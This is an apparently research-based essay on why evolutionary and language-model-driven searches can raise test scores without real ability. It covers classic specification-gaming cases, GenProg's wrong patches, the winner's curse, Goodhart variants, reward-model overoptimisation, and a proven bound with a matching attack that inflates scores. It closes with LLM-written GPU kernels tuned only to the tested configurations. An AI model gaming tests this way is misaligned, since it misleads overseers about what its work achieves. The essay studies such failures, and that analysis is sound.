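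The expert contributed even more. The handwritten rule scored far higher than evolution from scratch, and evolution then improved it. But starting with a higher-scoring program did not always lead to a better result. On the records used during the search, a 40-line program that started at 0.20 evolved to an average of 0.56, while a 134-line program that started at 0.30 reached only 0.39. The programs also differed in length and structure, so the reason is unclear.

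### What changes during a run

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, looked at the individual edits. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA (in which the model also writes down lessons from earlier attempts) on 6 mathematical problems and 10 programming contests. Most runs had about 100 rounds, but the final best program was typically only 6 steps from the starting program for mathematics and 4 for the contests, so most of the programs in a run did not lead to the best one.

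A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types. The most common type was tuning, which changes numbers in the program and leaves its method alone. Other types were more likely to raise the score:

- Adding or removing an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds of an improvement.
- Making the same calculation faster had 1.6 times the odds.
- Replacing a central part of the method had 1.55 times the odds.

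The first figure is the least reliable. It rests on only 104 edits, and this was the only type of edit on which the language model and a human checker did not agree well. Tuning still had some use, since it was more common among the ancestors of the final best programs than among edits in general.

The searches also restored code that the same line of descent had already deleted. In a typical run, this made up about 30% of the added lines. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored 0.99992 a few rounds later, deleted it again and then restored it a second time. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

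Some of this is expected, because a longer run has more deleted lines to match and undoing a bad change can be the right move. According to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that returned with different numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The figure therefore probably overstates the amount of wasted work.

The tuning experiment gives more direct evidence about the value of selection. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their constants. They used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose which values to try next, with a limit of 24 tests per program.

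Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers compared 15 of them with the final best score from the original run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one Heilbronn run, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886. Evolution still produced the structure of these programs, so the experiment shows only that tuning could often have replaced the later rounds while using far fewer resources.

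The network controllers are a similar example. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari read the code of a mediocre evolved controller and noticed that it overestimated the capacity of a good channel by a factor of five. Changing one constant from 11.8 to 2.19 raised the controller's worst score from 0.32 to 0.73 on the signal records used in the search, while the best of their search methods averaged 0.68.

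## How did earlier evolved systems pass tests without the intended ability?

The studies in the last section mostly trust a candidate's score. Researchers knew long before language models that this can be a mistake, because some of their best-scoring candidates lacked the intended ability. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from the researchers involved, many about such failures. The candidates in these stories and in some older reports exploited simulator bugs, scores that rewarded the wrong behaviour, unrepresentative test cases, or differences between the test and ordinary use.

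### Bugs in the simulator

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims used evolutionary search to design simulated animals. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved its joints, and both could evolve. Sims wanted creatures that could swim, walk or jump, and the tester measured how they moved in a simulated world.

Some of Sims's simulated swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator calculated motion accurately enough at normal speeds, but during fast movements its errors added up and pushed the creatures through the water unrealistically fast. Some of the jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these bugs, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming quotes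 his warning that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

Robert Feldt found a similar bug in 1997. He wanted software that could stop an aircraft landing on a carrier by adjusting the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. The tester simulated the landing and gave better scores for less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then sometimes recorded no stress, although the force would have destroyed a real aircraft.

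### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Sims's walking creatures gamed their test without exploiting a bug. Sims scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and tall, rigid creatures evolved that simply fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims solved the problem by letting each body settle before measuring its movement. His web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

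A corrected score can also be gamed, as Peter Krcah found when he evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold. When Krcah watched these creatures, he saw that each was a heavy head on a long pole. Instead of jumping, it tipped over head first and swung its foot high into the air.

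The tic-tac-toe case comes from a graduate course that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. Students entered programs in a five-in-a-row competition on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network, which could choose squares at almost any distance. The intended ability was good play, but the score counted only wins. Evolution produced networks that immediately chose a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. The story doesn't include the number of wins or how well the network played against programs that didn't crash.

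One of the best-documented cases involves real hardware. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution*, describe Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. He wanted 25,000 cycles per second from ten transistors, without the capacitor that normally sets the timing. A computer set the switches that connected the transistors, then took 20 readings of the circuit's output over two milliseconds. The score was

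a + k × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (25,000 − error)

Here a is the signal's amplitude, or strength, k is a constant, and the error is the difference between the average frequency and 25,000. A perfectly steady signal at the right frequency scores a + 25,000k. A signal that averages 20,000 cycles, with its lowest reading at 90% of its highest, scores a + 18,000k. A circuit at or below 60 cycles scores only a, so that hum from the 50-cycle mains supply does not count as oscillation.

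Layzell rewarded amplitude even if the signal was only noise, because his first experiments had shown that the search could not get started without this reward. Transistors are very unlikely to oscillate when a computer connects them at random.

Some high-scoring circuits turned out not to be oscillators. An oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The waves stayed steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Layzell had guarded against mains hum but not against other outside signals, and the scoring formula has no term that distinguishes a signal the circuit generates from one it picks up.

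Ten of the experiment's 20 runs produced real oscillators, all within 1% of the target frequency, although Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) presents the radio as the final result. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, gives the same figure. Neither account says how many of the other ten runs produced radios.

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University, could change its own scores. The program modified existing concepts and rules of thumb to make new ones, much as an evolutionary search does, and gave each a worth of up to 1,000 based on how useful it had been. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the program, describes a new rule whose worth quickly reached 999. Lenat couldn't see what made the rule so good, so he monitored it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, the rule added its own name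 to the list of discoverers.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), for which Johnson interviewed Lenat, gives a slightly different account, in which the rule searched the new concepts for the most valuable ones and entered itself as their creator. In both accounts, the rule's worth came from false credit. Lenat found this kind of behaviour hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't modify it.

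Eurisko also won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, largely through loopholes in the rules for designing fleets. For example, the first hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed only 99, so the first hit still left 100. Lenat didn't regard this as a failure, because his aim was to win the tournament. If he had wanted designs for real warships, this would have been gaming the test.

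### Tests that differ from ordinary use

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. Their test presented objects several times and rewarded or punished each network for eating them. The safe objects changed every generation, so that the networks would have to learn. However, safe and poisonous objects always alternated, and networks evolved that simply ate every other object, whatever it was. The researchers became suspicious because these networks had almost no connections. They solved the problem by randomizing the order of the objects.

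Charles Ofria's digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves, behaved differently during testing than at other times. Performing certain tasks let them copy faster. To study how they coped with frequent mutations, Ofria had to stop their copying speed from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

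Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying speeds still increased because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. Since a single test decided whether an organism survived, one that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing and could still benefit from the task later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

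The details of this episode come from Lehman and colleagues, who include Ofria. The episode does not appear in the abstract of *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), a study from this research.

Some evolved circuits also had the intended ability only in the laboratory where they evolved, because they depended on conditions present during every test. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish between a high tone and a low one. After 5,000 generations it did this perfectly, but only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and it relied on peculiarities of that chip. Some of Layzell's circuits worked only when connected to the oscilloscope he used to measure them, because it gave the current a path to ground. Some of his oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged.

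### Why the stories give no rate

The stories show that selection can produce candidates that pass a test without the intended ability, and that this has happened in many kinds of search, but they can't show how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the ordinary runs, so the same ten cases of gaming could have come from 20 runs or from 20,000. But the collection also leaves out any case that nobody noticed.

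Half of the radio experiment's 20 runs succeeded, so at most half could have ended with a radio. Lehman and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the score and the researcher's aim is probably the most common cause of surprises in evolutionary search. That may be true, but it is a judgement about surprises, so we can learn little from it about a typical run.

A suspicious result can also turn out to be genuine. Babak Hodjat evolved sets of rules for forwarding the right input signal. One solution seemed to have too few rules to work, so his team expected to find a bug in the scoring. They tested the solution on every possible case, and it was always right. It needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the software evaluated them.

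### GenProg and its patches

In automated program repair, researchers can count failures by inspecting each patch to see whether it fixes the bug. GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues and others introduced in 2009, evolves patches for faulty programs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) credits it with introducing repair based on a test suite, a collection of checks that a program should pass. The user supplies the faulty program and a suite that includes at least one test the program fails. The builder makes altered versions by deleting statements, or by adding or substituting code from elsewhere in the program. Each version's fitness score is the number of tests it passes, and the search stops when one passes them all.

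The intended ability is to fix the bug without damaging the rest of the program, but the score does little to guide the search towards it. Most of the bugs in GenProg's main evaluation had a single failing test, so the original program might pass 99 tests out of 100. An almost correct patch would probably also pass 99, so the score wouldn't distinguish it from the original program.

Lehman and colleagues describe several odd repairs. One test for a faulty sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the tester compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the tester then gave every candidate a perfect score because of how it handled missing files. When many perfect scores suddenly appeared, the researchers investigated and found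 the programs were still broken. A limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

Le Goues (2012) presented GenProg as automatic, scalable and competitive, and reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in widely used programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the reported patches and inspected those that passed. They did the same for two related systems: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries to avoid testing equivalent patches.

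| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Pass the original tests when run properly | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct on inspection | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs with at least one correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

GenProg reportedly fixed 55 bugs with a total of 414 patches, but only 1.2% of the patches were correct. For 37 of the bugs, no patch passed the tests. For another 16, some patches passed, but all of those were incorrect. The other 2 bugs had a correct patch.

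The patches that failed the original tests had been accepted because of errors in the tester. All 304 were for two programs:

- **The PHP language (167 patches).** The script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and the tester ran it with the patched version. A patch could therefore make the script crash, and the tester counted some crashes as passes.
- **The image library libtiff (137 patches).** Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. They did not check the image it produced.

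Another 105 patches passed the tests properly but were still wrong, because the suite lacked the cases that would have exposed them. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making it stop early. In libtiff, for instance, a faulty security check sometimes blocked valid files. The suite included a file that the check wrongly blocked, but no file that it needed to block. The patches removed the check, which reopened a hole that could let a remote attacker run code on the user's computer. Other patches left a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files.

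Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that only removes functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3. GenProg found passing patches for 18 bugs and correct patches for 2. GenProg's evolutionary search therefore did no better on this benchmark than trying deletions.

These figures are much stronger evidence than the anecdotes because Qi and colleagues provided a failing test for each wrong patch they analysed, and every patch they judged correct behaved like the developers' own fix. They could do this because GenProg's team had published its patches and testing software. The developers of PAR, another prominent system, did not share theirs despite repeated requests. The 1.2% figure applies only to GenProg and this benchmark. According to Qi and colleagues, 36 of the benchmark's 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did rather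 than errors.

### The response and later repair research

Weimer and Stephanie Forrest, two of GenProg's creators, co-wrote the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which is more favourable to GenProg. It describes GenProg as "often successful" and attributes the strange repairs to tests written with human programmers in mind. In the cases it describes, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. Qi and colleagues also say that the developers of GenProg's benchmark knew about the errors in the testing software and were working on them. The developers had already fixed one of the faults that affected PHP.

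These corrections would rule out many of the 304 patches that failed their own tests, but not the 105 that passed and were wrong. Ruling those out takes more test cases. Qi and colleagues corrected the tester, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The better tests stopped GenProg from accepting wrong patches but didn't help it find correct ones.

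One likely reason is that GenProg could not construct the necessary changes. A later system, SPR, could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could construct only 3 of those patches. GenProg's search may also have been inefficient, because a suite with one failing test gives it little guidance.

Later systems therefore used information from outside the test suite. CodePhage looks for a program that already handles a dangerous input correctly and transfers the relevant code. It repaired 10 defects in 7 programs. Prophet learned the features of successful human patches from a large collection of open-source changes. It uses them to judge which candidates are most likely to be correct, so it can choose between patches that pass the same tests. It produced correct patches for 14 bugs on GenProg's benchmark.

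## Why can the score rise when ability does not?

GenProg's wrong patches passed because the test suites left out the cases that would have exposed them. A score can also rise without ability when the tester has no bugs and every candidate is honest. Measurement noise can put a lucky candidate in the lead. Using the same test cases for many comparisons can fit the candidates to those cases. Or the score can be the wrong target, because it leaves out part of what the designers want. Testing the winner again helps to tell these causes apart:

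| Cause | Winner's score on the same cases | Winner's score on new cases of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | falls | falls |
| Reuse of test cases | stays high | falls |
| Wrong target | stays high | stays high |

### Noise

Suppose a search tests 100 candidates. Their true abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measurement adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points.

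1. The variances add up to 2² + 4² = 20, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5.
2. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 11.2 points above average.
3. Ability accounts for only 4 of the 20 units of variance. On average, only a fifth of the winner's lead is real, which is 2.2 points. The other 9 points are luck.

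Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for step 3, which holds when abilities and errors are normal and the errors average zero:

expected ability = average + (score − average) × ability variance / (ability variance + error variance)

The most able of the 100 candidates is about 5 points better than average, so the search finds less than half of the available improvement. If the designers test the winner again, its score will drop by about 9 points on average. The drop happens because the winner was lucky on the first test, though it could look like gaming.

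The usual name for this is the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain that it comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much. The same calculation shows what the designers gain from testing more candidates or from measuring each one more often:

| Candidates | Measurements of each | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead |
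|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 16 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

Testing 100 candidates four times each takes 400 measurements and does slightly better than testing 10,000 candidates once each. It also gives a much less misleading score.

Noise can do more damage in a loop, because a lucky score may stay on record. Suppose the winner above keeps its score of 11.2, and the builder then makes a candidate that is really 2 points better. The new candidate has only about a 4% chance of beating 11.2 in one measurement. Regularized evolution avoids this problem by removing candidates by age. Papers on the problem in language-model loops include *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026).

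### An experiment with agent scaffolds

Gideoni and colleagues found a large winner's curse in searches for agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question, for example by asking for a draft and then a correction. They compared ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, an earlier system for evolving scaffolds. Each search tested around 50 to 90 scaffolds and kept the one with the best score on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The tester ran each question three times. The 2025 AIME questions were the held-out test.

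The comparison was a majority vote, which needs no search. The model answers the same question five or ten times, and its most common answer becomes the final one.

Accuracy fell by more than 10% between the 2024 and 2025 questions for all three searches, but by only about 5% for the majority votes. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain a drop for every method but not the extra drop for the searches. Gideoni and colleagues then ran the winning scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, and accuracy was lower than during the search. The questions were the same, so at least this difference was due to luck in the original scores.

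Their figures also give a rough idea of how much luck can raise the best score. They estimate that it would take more than 60 runs per question to bring the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy down to 0.5 percentage points. With three runs, it would be about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points above its true accuracy, which is close to the extra drop. The estimate comes from a majority-vote scaffold, and evolved scaffolds may vary more or less.

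Running every scaffold 60 times would be expensive, so Gideoni and colleagues tried staged testing, which gives only the promising scaffolds a larger test. With staged testing, independent sampling chose a scaffold that did better on the 2025 questions than those chosen without it. This scaffold was level with a majority vote of ten answers, with a 49.5% chance of scoring higher in a single comparison. Better testing therefore recovered the performance lost to noisy selection, but the search still found nothing better than majority voting, a simple method designed by hand.

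### Reuse of the test cases

Rerunning the same 30 questions cannot show whether a scaffold merely suits those questions, even if every score is exact. Each result showing which of two candidates scored higher also gives the builder a little information about the test cases, so later candidates can fit them more closely.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves a limit on how far this can go. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate in the search has a measured score that exceeds its true average by more than

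r = B × √(((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N))

- B is the difference between the best and worst possible score on one case.
- k is the number of bits of feedback that the builder receives. A yes-or-no comparison is one bit.
- β is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.
- N is the number of test cases, which must be a random sample of the cases that matter.
- r is the margin of error. A candidate's true average is its average score over all the cases from which the sample came.

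The proof is short:

1. A builder that receives k yes-or-no answers can follow at most 2ᵏ different paths. At most 2^(k+1) candidates can appear on all of these paths together.
2. The feedback decides which path the builder takes, but the list of possible candidates doesn't depend on the test cases. For any one candidate on the list, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the chance of overstating its true average by more than r is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²).
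3. Multiplying this by 2^(k+1) limits the chance that any candidate on the list is overstated by that much. Setting the product equal to β and solving for r gives the formula.

The table uses β = 0.05. Its first row applies the formula with no feedback, and the others are Gallego's examples.

| Feedback to the builder | Bits | Margin with 3 test cases | Test cases needed for a margin of 0.1 B |
|---|---|---|---|
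| None | 0 | 0.78 B | about 185 |
| Ten yes-or-no comparisons | 10 | 1.33 B | about 530 |
| Three precise scores in each of ten rounds | 1,920 | 14.9 B | about 67,000 |

A score can never be wrong by more than B, so a margin of 1.33 B guarantees nothing. The first row shows that three cases give little information about a candidate, even without a search. Each yes-or-no comparison adds about 35 cases to the number needed for a margin of 0.1 B.

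The last row is probably far too pessimistic for a real search, because the formula counts every bit the tester sends, including the last digits of each score, whether or not the builder uses them.

### An attack that matches the limit

Gallego also describes a builder that can get near this wide margin, inflating its score at the same rate. The attack assumes that a program can recognise which of m equally common groups a test case belongs to, and can score σ above or below some base level on any group it chooses. For example, the groups could be input sizes, with the program using a fast method for some and a slow one for others.

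The attack works as follows:

1. The builder divides the groups into pairs.
2. For each pair, it submits a candidate that does well on one group, badly on the other and normally on the rest. The tester compares it with a candidate that performs at the base level on everything.
3. The answer shows which group in the pair has more test cases.
4. The final candidate does well on the more common group in every pair and badly on the other.

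The gains and losses cancel out across all possible cases, so the final candidate is no better than the base level. Its measured score still rises because the gains apply to more of the test cases than the losses do. For example, if one group has five of the 48 test cases and its partner has three, that pair raises the measured score by 2σ/48.

The average inflation is at least (σ/8) × √(m/N) if there are at least four test cases per group. With 48 cases, 12 groups and the largest possible σ, six comparisons guarantee an average inflation of about 3 points on a scale of 100, and the gain in Gallego's simulation was 14 points. Both the attack and the limit grow with the square root of the number of comparisons divided by the number of cases. Therefore, no general proof could shrink the margin much without excluding some builders or some kinds of program.

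Gallego proves a tighter limit for programs that can only name individual cases, when there are too many possible cases to guess. If a program names L cases and the likeliest case has probability p, the average inflation is at most 2σL × √(p/N). With 100,000 equally likely input sizes, 128 named sizes and 2,048 test cases, the limit is 0.018σ. A program that can recognise 128 groups gains about 0.14σ from the same number of test cases.

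This protection disappears if the program groups cases by range, such as small and large inputs. In another simulation, with 25,600 equally likely values, grouping by range produced nearly 50 times as much inflation as naming single values.

### The wrong target

More test cases reduce the problems above, but they don't help if the score measures the wrong thing on every case. Goodhart's law describes this danger. Its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which selection or intervention can break the connection between a score and a goal.

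They call the effect of noise *regressional* Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the example with 100 candidates, and they consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the score tracks the goal for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. Similarly, Feldt's aircraft simulator went wrong only for enormous forces.

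In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the score without getting closer to the goal, like a teacher who changes students' grades. The program that deleted GenProg's answer files likewise raised its score without getting better at the task. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, which may not be true, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. This variant doesn't fit a search that relies on random mutation, because nothing in the search has its own goals.

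In the formula for normal errors, a higher score always means higher expected ability, so testing more candidates never makes the winner worse on average. But it can if the test rewards the wrong target. Suppose the tester measures ability exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault and gets the top score with only average ability. The other candidates' abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points.

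| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one exploits the fault | Best honest candidate, points above average | Winner's average ability, points above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 7.7 | 0.0 |

Testing more candidates at first produces a more capable winner and later a less capable one, but the winner's score never goes down. A designer who tried only ten candidates would probably never see this problem.

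### Best-of-n selection

Researchers have measured this rise and fall in *best-of-n* selection. A language model writes n answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Best-of-n is a single round of selection with no mutation or inheritance. The scorer is usually a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

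In 2022, Gao and colleagues needed a cheap substitute for human judgement, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true standard. They used its preferences to train smaller scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then selected answers with the smaller scorers and measured the winners with the large one. The true quality of the winners followed the curve

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

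R is the improvement over a single random answer, and d measures how far selection moves the output from the model's ordinary answers. The positive numbers α and β depend on the scorer, and this β is unrelated to the one in Gallego's formula. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data with n up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 answers, where R is 1. At 1,000 answers R is 0.95, and at 60,000 it is 0.66. R falls slowly because d grows very slowly with n.

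Normally distributed noise cannot explain a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when answers differ from those in the scorer's training data. Larger scorers and more training data reduced the problem. Their experiment can't show how often best-of-n fails with human judges, because the large reward model's scores also differ from what people want.

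### What later work found

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether the decline happens depends on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work this out for best-of-n. Let u be an answer's rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that rank. The expected quality of the winner is then

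V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

As n grows, nearly all the weight moves to the highest ranks. With 64 answers, about half the weight is on the top 1%. A scorer can therefore rank most answers well and still choose bad winners. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(n) can fall only if Q(u) falls somewhere.

They then consider scores that equal true quality, which has an upper limit, plus an independent error. An extremely high score could come from a very good answer or from a very large error, and the type of error determines which is more likely:

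- With normal errors, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score is good evidence of quality. The winner keeps improving towards the best possible answer.
- With Laplace errors, which are large more often, the winner's quality levels off above the average.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from Student's t distribution, an extreme score eventually says almost nothing about quality. The winner's quality returns to that of a random answer.

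If the scorer's errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, the winner can be worse than a random choice, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where this kind of error caused a decline, the scorer's rank accuracy was still 83%.

Declines were uncommon in real data, however. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. In one of the six, accuracy was highest with two answers and fell 5.9 percentage points by the time there were 32. In three others, accuracy fell from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

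The concentration of failures in code matters for language-model-driven search, which mostly evolves programs. But the same failure rate may not apply, because reward models judge a program by reading it, while most testers in these searches run it. A sample of 32 answers also cannot show what would happen with thousands.

The risk of decline depends on the scorer as well as the task, so results can differ even on the same test. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls with ordinary best-of-n but improves steadily with more pessimistic scoring. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on GSM8K with up to 256 answers and found no statistically clear decline.

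*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much selection a scorer can support. In its theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the limit on how far selection may move the output (the square of d in the curve above). Once K exceeds ln M, stronger selection adds nothing and may do harm.

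They tested this with scorers trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best n for each. The predicted form fitted the peak gains very well, although ln M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest scorer. Both forms imply sharply diminishing returns from extra training data. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

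### When selection still improves ability

Selection works as long as the candidates with the highest scores are better on average than those just below them. In the example with noise, the winner's score was mostly luck, but the winner was still 2.2 points better than a random candidate. A score that exaggerates an improvement can therefore be useful for choosing parents, even if it is too inaccurate to publish as a measure of ability.

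Early gains are usually more trustworthy than late ones. At the start of a search, candidates often differ a lot in ability. Later, most descend from the same few parents and perform almost equally well, while the measurement error stays the same. If the standard deviation of ability in the example falls from 2 points to 0.5, the winner of 100 candidates still scores about 10 points above average, but its real advantage is less than 0.2 points. Measured improvements can therefore stay the same size long after ability has stopped rising.

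Gallego's limit has to hold for every possible builder, including one designed only to exploit the test, like the builder in the matching attack. An ordinary builder mostly proposes changes that could help on all cases, such as a faster calculation, and such changes raise the true average along with the score. A margin of 1.33 B means the score alone cannot prove an improvement is real, but it doesn't mean the improvement is probably false. In Gallego's kernel searches, which used only a few test cases and gave the builder detailed feedback, 37 of 53 gains still transferred to the held-out test.

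## How often do language-model-driven searches game their tests?

In Gallego's kernel searches, 16 of 53 gains (almost a third) did not transfer to the held-out test. This share doesn't measure how often the searches gamed their tests. Some of the 16 failures were harmless, and some kernels passed the held-out test because the task description had revealed it. Gallego looked for the cause of each failure, so these cases can be told apart.

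### Kernels that are fast only in the tested cases

Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, wrote kernels for Apple's graphics processors on 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. Each search started from a working kernel and ran for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model received the best kernel so far and detailed test results, then wrote a new version, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Nobody instructed the models to exploit the test.

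The tester ran each kernel in a few configurations, usually three, such as three input sizes. It scored the kernel by the geometric mean of its speeds, each as a share of the hardware's limit, and gave a score of 0 if any output was wrong. After the search, the final kernel also ran in a held-out configuration, which the search had never measured, with a new size, a different mathematical parameter or differently distributed data. An improvement counted as a gain if it was at least 5% over the original kernel, and the gain counted as transferred if the kernel was also at least 5% faster in the held-out configuration.

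| Cause | Gains affected | Result on the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning for the tested configurations | 9 | little or no gain, usually slower than the original |
| Errors in code that the tests never ran | 2 | wrong output |
| Overfitting to the sizes or data in the tests | 3 | little or no gain |
| No room for improvement in the held-out configuration | 2 | little or no gain, harmless |
| Special code for a held-out configuration that the task description revealed | 4 | passed |

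The clearest case of tuning involves the sumcheck protocol, which cryptographers use to verify a large sum. One step of it multiplies values from d tables of numbers. All the tested configurations had d = 2, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a shortcut for that value. In simplified form, the kernel works like this:

```
read d from the input settings
if d is 2:
    use a short calculation written for d = 2
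otherwise:
    use the general calculation
```

In the search's own tests, this kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the original. The held-out configuration had d = 3 and different arithmetic, so the kernel used the general calculation and ran at only 0.90 times the original speed. The task description required kernels to read d at run time and to work for other values. This kernel did both, but it was optimized for only one value of d.

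Tuning can also make a kernel slower on the held-out version of a task without any such branch, so a reviewer who searched the code for suspicious conditions would miss the problem. On a different task, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine so that each thread (one of the kernel's many parallel strands) used its own small table. The tested version needs three copies of the routine per thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The held-out version needs 15 copies, which overflow the processor's fastest storage, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the original speed.

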